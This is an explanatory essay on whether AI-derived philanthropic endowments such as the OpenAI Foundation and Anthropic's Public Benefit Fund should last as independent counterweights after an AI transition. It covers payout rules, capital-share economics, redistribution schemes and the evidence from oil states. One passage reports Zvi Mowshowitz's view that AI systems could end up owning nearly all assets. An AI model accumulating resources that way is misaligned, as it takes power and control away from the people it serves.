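# Endowed foundations as independent counterweights after an AI transition

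## What is an endowed foundation, and why does AI wealth raise the question of how long it should last?

An endowment is a pool of assets that an institution invests to fund work for many years. Universities, hospitals, museums and churches have endowments that support their own activities. An endowed foundation does little besides invest its assets and give money away, mostly as grants to other organisations. After the founding gift, it needs no customers, members or further donors. A government that dislikes its grants cannot simply cut its budget, and the foundation can keep making grants when public interest falls.

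How long an endowment lasts depends mainly on its investment return and its payout rate, the share of its assets that it spends or grants in a year. A foundation whose investments earn 5% a year after inflation can pay out 5% and keep its purchasing power level for as long as that return holds up. If it pays out 10%, the endowment shrinks by about 5% a year and halves in thirteen or fourteen years. If it pays out 1%, the endowment doubles in about eighteen years. A founder can also set a rule for how long the foundation lasts. A perpetual foundation has no end date, while a limited-life foundation must spend its assets and close by a set date or event, such as the twentieth anniversary of the founder's death.

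### How American law treats charitable money

The largest AI fortunes are American, so the categories of US tax law matter. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company; the Gates Foundation and the Lilly Endowment are the biggest. A public charity either draws support from a wider public or does work that the law treats as public in itself, such as running a university or hospital. Harvard University is a public charity with a very large endowment.

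A private foundation must distribute about 5% of its assets each year, while a public charity has no such minimum. The difference came up in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the transcript of a July 2026 discussion between Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, and Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving. Many foundations seem to treat the legal minimum as a target, and Berger gave 5% as the typical rate.

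Donors who do not want to run a foundation often use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives cash or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later, with no yearly minimum. American donor-advised funds hold roughly $300 billion, about half a year of the country's charitable giving. Reich called these funds a scandal, partly because the sponsor earns fees on whatever stays invested and so has a reason to keep it there. Berger was less troubled, saying that they pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than private foundations do. Reich accepted that industry publications report roughly 15 to 20% but pointed out that they give no figures for individual funds, so the average could include accounts that have paid out nothing for decades.

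None of these rules sets a closing date. A private foundation that meets its 5% payout requirement every year can last forever if its investments do well enough, and a public charity or donor-advised fund can hold its assets without legal pressure to spend them. American law therefore leaves lifespan almost entirely to whoever controls the money.

### The size and form of the new AI endowments

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that an October 2025 reorganisation had left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The foundation held shares in the business then worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the foundation, which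 is relevant to the foundation's independence.

In its first tax filing since the reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation reported that on 31 December 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. The total is $167 billion, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is more than Harvard, the Lilly Endowment or the Gates Foundation has, and it makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The company's valuation has risen since, so the stake is probably worth more now.

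Over the same year the foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 0.025% of the $167 billion. Its spending in 2026 is a better guide, because the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and completed the reorganisation only in late October. In March, Taylor forecast in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article on the same tax filing. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience,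 though Taylor announced that sum without a timetable.

Under the 5% rule, a private foundation with $167 billion would have to distribute something like $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is still a public charity. Its $1 billion of commitments is about 0.6% of its year-end assets. Berger suspected that it would eventually become a private foundation and be subject to the rule. Nearly all of its wealth is a stake in one company, so distributing that much would probably mean selling shares or giving them away.

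Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen another legal form. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later it filed its registration statement for a stock market listing (the S-1). Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two texts and quotes the S-1's passage on the fund, which states that Anthropic had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. The S-1 does not mention a stockholder vote. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, which makes the fund's holding worth about $70 billion.

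Anthropic's board may choose to add up to another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone and stays there for most of a six-month trading period. The first milestone is measured from the offering price, so it would be $124.50 a share.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It is not a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers both private foundations and public charities, so the 5% rule does not apply to it. Anthropic says it chose this structure for flexibility, since the fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or send money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI. The company has promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund,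 the board decides what the fund distributes, and the fund may transfer, donate or sell its shares. Those shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). For now the fund is a subsidiary with a charitable purpose, but it could become an endowed foundation, or the company could spend it within a few years.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). About half of Anthropic's employees have also promised shares under a scheme in which the company matches their gifts, and for early staff the match was three to one (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic puts the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching scheme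 together at roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion at a company value of around $1.5 trillion. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves perhaps $100 billion for employees' gifts and the match, though this estimate is rough because the company has published no breakdown. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard 2026).

Anthropic's founders still own the shares they have pledged to give away, and their pledges don't specify how they will give. They could create perpetual foundations, put the money in donor-advised funds, or give very large sums directly to existing charities. The biggest decisions about lifespan are therefore still ahead at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI an institution already holds the assets and has to decide how fast to spend them.

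### Why the lifespan is in question

In July, Berger roughly estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together had about $400 billion in philanthropic assets. If they spent 10% of it a year, which Berger thought was "not a crazy assumption", they would give $40 billion annually. That is about five times what the Gates Foundation gives, but it would raise total American giving by less than a tenth. Reich doubted that rate, saying that in the two earlier waves of new wealth, giving even among the wealthy stayed at around 1 or 1.5% a year despite public campaigns to move private fortunes into philanthropy. At 1 to 1.5%, $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Both sums depend on the share prices of two young companies and could be badly wrong in either direction.

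A foundation with ordinary returns will be small within a few decades if it spends 10% a year, but will outlive its founders if it spends 1%. Reich has found that wealthy people in Silicon Valley mostly want their giving to be highly effective, finished within their lifetimes and run by few staff. Reich thinks they can usually have two of the three. They tend to see the century-old American foundations, with their large buildings and payrolls, as a warning.

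Beliefs about AI give some of these donors another reason to hurry. Several heads of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, within years, and some expect material abundance to follow. Reich argued that if they are right, fewer causes may need charitable money in ten or twenty years, so donors who share the forecast should spend before then.

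### The argument for lasting endowments

The case for keeping the money starts from the same forecast but draws the opposite conclusion. It concerns the period after the AI transition, once AI has taken over much economically valuable work and institutions have settled into new arrangements. On this view, overall abundance would not guarantee that power or income was widely spread, and the organisations that now argue with governments and large companies might have lost their influence. A foundation with its own assets could then serve as a counterweight, an organisation able to contest the decisions of governments or dominant companies because neither controls its money or its leadership.

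The argument is a chain of five claims, and its conclusion depends on all of them.

1. *Needs persist or grow.* Important problems remain after the transition that markets and governments will not deal with unprompted. The gains from AI may stay with a small group of owners. New moral questions may also arise, among them how to treat digital minds, which are AI systems that have, or might have, experiences or interests of their own.
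2. *Other independent money becomes scarce.* Civil society, meaning the organisations outside government and business such as unions, charities, churches, campaign groups and nonprofit news media, loses much of its income or influence. If it did not, endowed foundations would be one more source of funds among many.
3. *The endowment keeps its value and its independence.* Its assets survive crashes, taxation, confiscation and poor management through the whole transition, and its trustees remain free to oppose the company whose shares made it rich as well as the state whose laws allow it to exist.
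4. *The foundation uses its money to check power and does not add to it.* A large fund under a few self-appointed trustees is itself a concentration of power. The argument requires that such a fund should on balance make other powerful bodies more answerable.
5. *Keeping the money does more good than spending it sooner.* Every dollar in an endowment is a dollar that did not go to malaria, to AI safety research or to shaping the transition itself. The later use has to beat the best earlier one, after allowing for investment growth and for the chance that the money never reaches its purpose.

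Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Suppose inequality stays severe after the transition, but ordinary people, richer than before in absolute terms, give generously to unions and campaigns. The needs would be real, but independent money to meet them would not be scarce. Or suppose independent money does become scarce, but the AI shares behind a foundation lose nine-tenths of their value in the same decade. The foundation would be badly needed but have too little money to help. A foundation that kept every dollar but was accountable to nobody might spend a century promoting its founders' politics. And an endowment could do everything its founders hoped and still have been a mistake, if spending the same money in the 2020s would have prevented the concentration of power it later fought.

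These five claims are less likely to be true together than each is on its own. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. But the chances are not independent, and the connections between the claims can make the argument stronger or weaker. If AI companies stay immensely valuable, an endowment of AI shares keeps its worth and gains are more likely to remain concentrated, so those two claims tend to be true or false together. However, the foundation would then also own part of the concentrated wealth, which makes it harder to believe that it would act as a check.

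Failure at one link does not always mean that the donor should spend everything now, either. A donor who came to think that civil society would stay well funded might still hold money back for a few years to learn more before giving, but would have lost the reason for building an institution meant to outlast the transition.

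## Would the gains from AI stay concentrated once the transition is over?

Whether needs outlast the AI transition depends largely on who owns things afterwards. New technologies have made huge fortunes before, but over time heirs have squandered some, wars and taxes have cut into others, and rising wages have made most other people richer. A foundation that hopes to be a counterweight in 2080 needs some reason to think that this time the wealth will stay concentrated.

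### How concentration could become permanent

The fullest case that the gains would stay concentrated is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a large war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future, because they expect capital to replace labour more easily than it has so far.

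Capital means everything productive apart from human work, such as machines, buildings and software. In rich countries, its owners have historically received 20 to 40% of national income, called the capital share, and workers have received the rest. So far, accumulating capital has tended to limit its own effect on inequality. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and the workers who can use them become more valuable.

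Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Doubling the capital available to each worker shrinks the share of income that goes to owners of capital if the elasticity is below 1, and raises it if the elasticity is above 1. If owners start with a third of all income, the doubling would leave them with 20% at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 41% at an elasticity of 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the American economy.

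If machines could do every part of a worker's job, including building and repairing other machines, labour would no longer be scarce. Owners could keep adding robots without each one becoming much less useful, and the share of income going to capital would climb towards 100%. People might still have jobs, even very well-paid ones, but the economy would be so large that all wages together would make up a very small share of total income.

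Income inequality would then come to resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where the Gini for income might settle. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

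People would also lose the chance to become owners through work. Today a young person can save from their wages, and a founder with a good idea can become richer than people who inherited their wealth. Founders and early employees receive a good part of the growth in new companies, so existing investors don't capture all of it. If AI systems start the companies instead, that source of turnover among the wealthy would disappear, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn another.

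The gaps could then widen, because some people save more than others and because large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors cannot. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 8%, the first will be two and a half times as large after fifty years. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and foundations that spend slowly to increase their share of wealth in the same way.

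A similar problem arises between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest, by bringing modern equipment to underused workers. If production no longer needs workers, a country's income per person will depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start.

An earlier argument from the blog No Set Gauge, which Scott Alexander summarised and answered on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is that inequality would persist but not widen. Everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate and keep their rank. Whoever did well out of AI shares just before the transition would stay among the richest permanently. The disagreement over whether inequality would widen hardly matters to a donor deciding how long a foundation should last, because the concentration doesn't fade by itself in either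 account.

### What the current figures show

American workers' share of income is at a record low. The labour share of nonfarm business income fell from a high of 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It dropped to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By another measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

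EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) gives the main wealth figures from a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The wealthiest tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of American wealth and the bottom half about 2%. The richest 1% hold about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion. By Barr's rough estimate, the 400 richest individuals hold about 4%, up from 3% in 2022.

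Most of the fall in the labour share came before today's AI systems existed, so these numbers don't show that the Trammell and Patel mechanism is already at work. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and has mostly been between 54 and 57% since 2010. Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital also account for some of the fall.

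The decline has been particularly steep over the past year, which could reflect AI or an ordinary boom. Corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and profits can grow faster than pay for a while without any lasting change in the value of labour. Barr said that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and that "no one knows" how widely its benefits will spread, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). A few quarters of data on income shares cannot show whether labour has stopped being the bottleneck. A more telling sign would be returns on capital that stayed high while the stock of machines grew very fast.

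### Would the capital share really rise that far?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation plus the reward they want for waiting. Fast progress in AI raises depreciation, because next year's chip makes this year's much less valuable. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. Albrecht thinks accumulation could stop well before labour's share became negligible, with capital's share at perhaps 60, 70 or 80%.

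That is a good objection to the limiting case, but a lot of concentration would remain. If capital income followed the same distribution as wealth, the richest 1% of Americans would get about 13% of national income from their assets at a capital share of 40%, and about 23% at a capital share of 70%. At either share, workers would still have earnings to save and governments would still have wages to tax or subsidise, so the hierarchy would be less rigid than the one Trammell and Patel describe.

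Other critics think people will keep paying for work done by humans. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that audiences want human podcasters and artists because they are human. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to AI-generated ones. Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and crafts as machine-made goods get cheap. He claims only that the labour share will not shrink to zero, not that it will hold at its present level.

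Trammell takes this seriously enough to show how powerful the effect could be, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so this person has only a mild taste for the human touch. Prices follow the value of one more unit of each good. With L fixed at 1 and K at 5, machine-made goods take about 48% of spending. If K doubles to 10, they take about 1%. The person already has so many of them that another is worth almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the humans.

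Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because enjoying a human performance takes time and the alternatives will keep getting better. New inventions also raise the limit on what machine-made goods can offer, which the formula fixes at ten. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Analogies like this cannot settle the question, and Trammell grants that he may be wrong about people's taste for human work. But even a high labour share might not help most workers, because a few star entertainers could earn most of it, leaving typical wages a tiny part of the economy.

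In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that present ownership would survive at all. He points out that the forecast assumes humans will remain the main holders of capital and the law will protect private property on any scale. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly all assets if they can own them. People might badly need a foundation's help in that world, but the foundation would probably have lost its assets along with everyone else.

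### Redistribution and control of the capital

Governments could tax the owners and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this should become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. States now let people keep much of what they earn in order to encourage work and enterprise, and that reason would disappear. People also tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in, since voters who reject wealth taxes today may feel differently about a permanent class of owners who do no work.

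Taxing capital is difficult in practice because capital can move between countries. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes a decade or more for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital. At a return of 100%, it takes one year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital would hold inequality down, and they are not confident that countries will adopt one. Albrecht adds that savers can avoid even a global tax by saving less. Fewer machines then get built, and wages fall if the economy still uses workers. The state could compensate workers with transfers, but it would have to keep making them.

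Rich states already make large transfers to people whose work has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Anson Ho, both at Epoch AI, argue from this that such support need not end once labour loses its value. They see the welfare state as a kind of standing agreement in which each taxpayer pays partly because the others fund a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't. Such an agreement could in principle last indefinitely, but it could also break down, so they rank redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give to citizens.

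| Scheme | What citizens receive | Citizens' control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on assets that the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder, wherever the firm operates |
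| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect the dividends themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus devices that can shut down some equipment | They can halt production, much as workers do in a strike |

The ranking may not always hold. A democratic state that used its shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than millions of small, scattered shareholdings would. Ownership may also not stay spread out for long if people can sell their shares. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how ordinary Russians received shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse and mostly sold them cheaply, and how control passed to a few people within a decade. The post therefore proposes shares in future resources that nobody can sell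 or use as collateral.

The top row matters most for endowed foundations. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of the robots value each other's cooperation and happen to make it conditional on each owner giving something to the public every year. The public would receive its income without any government policy. But a shock could upset the arrangement, or the owners could renegotiate it among themselves, and the public would have no way to enforce it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

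An endowment is somewhat more secure than that, because the donor has already given the money up and cannot take it back. But the people it helps still have no claim on it and no say in who runs it, so as a way of supporting a population it belongs in the same row of the table as any other gift. A better argument for such foundations is that they could press governments to adopt one of the schemes further down, or defend one already in place.

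### Poverty, standing and power

The harms of lasting concentration fall under at least three headings, and economic growth does not affect them in the same way.

Material poverty is the kind of poverty that abundance could end. That possibility best supports Reich's suggestion, in the Asterisk discussion, that a rich world after artificial general intelligence might have fewer causes needing charity. Zvi thinks a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort if the economy grew as Trammell and Patel imagine. Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate, Alexander jokes that the worst outcome for his readers is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

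Sharing the gains still depends on someone deciding to pay. That seems reasonably likely within rich countries, where the state already supports many people. It is much less likely for people in poor countries, whose main route to growth may have closed and whose governments may own little of the capital. In 2025 the United States cut its foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year, about as much as Berger thought the new AI donors might give annually. Private money on that scale could relieve a lot of poverty abroad, and it would go further if AI made food and medicine very cheap. As a basic income for Americans, the same $40 billion would come to about $120 per person per year.

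Growth can make everyone richer without changing anyone's relative standing. Thompson thinks people judge their lives mainly by comparison with others, and that social media has made the comparisons harsher by showing everybody how the rich live. Zvi is less worried and cites a recent meta-study in *Nature* which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. The LessWrong post argues that a permanent gap would still matter, even among people who are rich by today's standards, because resources may eventually buy extra years of life as well as luxuries.

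Whoever is right, a foundation can do very little to change people's relative standing by handing out money. The $400 billion that Berger estimated for all AI philanthropy is about 0.2% of American household wealth. Giving all of it to the poorer half of Americans would produce a one-time increase in their share of that wealth, from about 2% to about 2.2%. Only the state could shift the distribution much further.

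Political power is relative too, and most of the case for counterweights depends on this. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says the rich can turn money into influence by tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons or buying up news media. If workers also lost the leverage that comes from being needed, even a prosperous population could have very little say in how its country was run. Growth alone would not correct this, and might make it worse by giving the people at the top more money to spend.

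Foundations can do more here because they do not have to pay for all of the change they want. Reich argued in the Asterisk discussion that even the richest philanthropist cannot provide a successful programme to everyone for ever, so the programme has to spread through the market or, more likely, through government. Fifty million dollars would be negligible if distributed to the public as capital, but it might influence how a government used trillions if it were spent on designing a universal capital scheme, testing it and defending it in court.

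How well a foundation could act as a counterweight after the transition depends partly on how much its opponents can spend. In his Forethought essay, Trammell counts legal services, marketing and political persuasion among "contest goods", whose value to a buyer depends on how much rivals buy. In some contests, extra spending soon stops helping. For example, once both sides of a lawsuit have good lawyers, the strength of the evidence may decide it. In others, such as some wars, the biggest spender almost always wins. A foundation with a steady budget could compete in the first kind of contest even against opponents who had become a thousand times richer, but it would lose in the second kind unless its budget kept pace with theirs. Lawsuits and independent audits are probably closer to the first kind, and mass advertising to the second.

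## Would other independent organisations lose their money and influence?

Suing a ministry or investigating a large company takes money that the ministry or company does not control. Much of that money now comes from people with jobs, through union dues, church collections, newspaper subscriptions and small monthly gifts. If it stops coming after the AI transition, foundations may be among the few organisations left that can afford long lawsuits and investigations.

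In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the pessimistic view its usual name, gradual disempowerment. They argued that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, and that humans could gradually lose influence as AI replaced that work, without any sudden takeover. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil, which lets some governments prosper without a productive population. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

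### Four ways automation could weaken civil society

Workers could lose the leverage that strikes give them. A strike succeeds when stopping work costs the employer more than giving in. Suppose a stoppage costs a company $10 million a day. If AI systems can keep nine-tenths of the business running, the cost falls to $1 million a day, while the strikers lose as much pay as before. Strikes have also helped win political rights. Trammell and Ho describe the view that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because industry needed literate workers living close together in cities. Such workers could organise easily and strike if elites refused them political representation.

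Unions can still win protection from AI where employers need their members. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, made generative AI a central issue of its 2023 strike. Its agreement protects writers' work and credit but does not settle whether studios may train models on their scripts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) covers this and other union responses and concludes that they are uneven and reach only a minority of workers. AI companies' own staff have had unusual leverage because their skills are scarce. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) uses this case to argue that AI workers can steer the technology. These workers would lose their leverage if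 AI systems took over AI research.

Dues and small gifts would shrink along with wages. A union with 100,000 members who earn $60,000 each and pay 1.5% in dues collects $90 million a year. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest take a 20% pay cut, it collects $36 million, and its lawyers cost as much as before. Churches, campaign groups and local newspapers would lose income in a similar way. A state could reduce these losses by giving everyone an income, since people could use it to pay dues. But the organisations' budgets would then depend on the generosity of a government they might want to criticise.

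Governments could come to depend less on their citizens. Drago and Laine think powerful institutions look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten rulers' hold on power through votes or revolt. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies pushed corporate taxes in rich countries towards the shares that oil supplies in those two, a government would lose less money by neglecting schools and courts. It would also lose less by closing a newspaper or a campaign group, even if that left the public frightened and unproductive.

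Organisations that lost their mass income would have to turn to the state or to a few rich donors. A campaign group that gets half its budget from one technology billionaire cannot easily investigate that person's company, whereas a group with 50,000 small donors can offend any one of them without losing much income. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a loop in which inequality gives elites more influence and weakened democracies then do less to reduce inequality. Dependent charities would make that loop harder to break, because charities and unions are among the bodies that normally press for redistribution. AI's need for capital has also given the technology industry a stronger interest in capturing its regulators, according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026).

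### What happened in states that live on oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments live mainly on income from a resource. Theorists usually assume that this income weakens civil society by helping the state buy off or repress independent associations. But according to *The Transnational Dimensions of Civil Society in Gulf Rentier States*, they have rarely studied civil society itself. Most of the statistics are about democracy or protest, which are only rough substitutes for measures of civil society.

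Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, tested whether oil and gas revenue stops mass nonviolent campaigns from starting, using data on autocracies from 1945 to 2013. A campaign counted if at least 1,000 people took part and it aimed to change the regime, secede or expel an occupier. Such campaigns began 142 times, which works out at a little under 2% of the years studied. Pinckney found no reliable effect with a straight-line relationship, but a curve fitted much better. In the version with a full set of controls, oil and gas revenue changes the log-odds of a new campaign by

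0.260r − 0.061r²,

where r is the natural logarithm of one plus the revenue per person in dollars. The controls include population, national income, elections and the time since the last campaign.

By this formula, the odds rise slightly up to about $7 of oil revenue per person, return to the no-oil level at about $70, and then keep falling. They are about a third of the no-oil level at $1,000 per person and about 6% of it at $10,000. Many of the highest revenue figures come from small Gulf monarchies, so the estimates at high revenues may partly reflect other things those countries have in common. Pinckney also left out democracies, because earlier research suggests that existing democratic institutions prevent most of the damage.

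Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) objected that most earlier studies compared one country with another, so something else about oil states could explain why they were autocratic. They instead followed each country over time and found no link between growing dependence on resources and weaker democracy.

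Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from the published version of that study and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most resource-rich states grew more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross answered that other countries had moved much further towards democracy.

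They attribute the change to nationalisation. Until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and in the 1970s governments seized it. If this explanation is right, the comparison with AI depends on who gets the profits. As long as AI companies keep most of them, governments still need ordinary taxpayers and the oil-state mechanism hardly applies. It would start to apply if the state taxed the companies very heavily or took them over. A generous basic income or a large sovereign wealth fund might need the same revenue, so a policy that spread the gains could also make the government less dependent on its citizens.

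Later studies have not settled the matter. Wokker, Wiskich and Breunig (2020) found no effect of resource income on overall scores for political rights or civil liberties between 1975 and 2015, though scores for political pluralism and participation fell. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a resource curse when they did not control for earlier institutions that favour democracy. Some political scientists attribute the apparent worldwide pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil, and it has remained one.

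Some more direct evidence about organisations comes from *The global participation backlash* (Dupuy 2017), which reports that many resource-rich countries have passed laws restricting civil society groups, and that government-friendly groups have ended up in places meant for independent ones. *Foreign agents?* (Breyel and Grigoriadis 2016) models why a dictator would restrict civil society groups. In the model, citizens who are more densely organised can threaten a revolution more credibly, and a ruler with oil income has more to protect.

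Oil wealth doesn't always leave citizens poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt, and they worry that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove that fear. Prosperity doesn't necessarily protect civil society either, since Omanis live far better than their grandparents did but are still not allowed to form political parties.

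A field experiment gives cleaner evidence that taxation itself leads people to make demands. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent property tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods among the city's 356. Jonathan Weigel found in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant roughly a day's household income.

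People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who did not. Registered taxpayers were more likely to take part, which suggests that residents were bargaining over money they had not yet handed over. One resident asked why they should pay when erosion threatened their neighbourhoods and the government did nothing.

The experiment may not tell us much about rich democracies. Most residents had never faced a formal tax before, and ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, cautions that the effect might fade as people get used to it. Automation would also do the reverse, taking people off the tax rolls after generations of paying, voting and joining groups, and they might keep those habits for a long time. The research makes the revenue channel quite plausible for autocracies and weak states, but much less certain for a country like Norway or the United States.

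### How unions and charities were doing before AI

Mass organisations in the United States were shrinking long before AI could do much office work. About 35% of American workers belonged to a union at the peak in the 1940s, according to Futurism's *Worker's World*. That share had fallen to 20.1% by 1983 and 9.9% by 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In private companies it was 5.9% in 2024, and about half of all union members now work for some level of government. A fall in private-sector jobs would therefore weaken a movement that is already small in that sector and make it rely even more on government employees.

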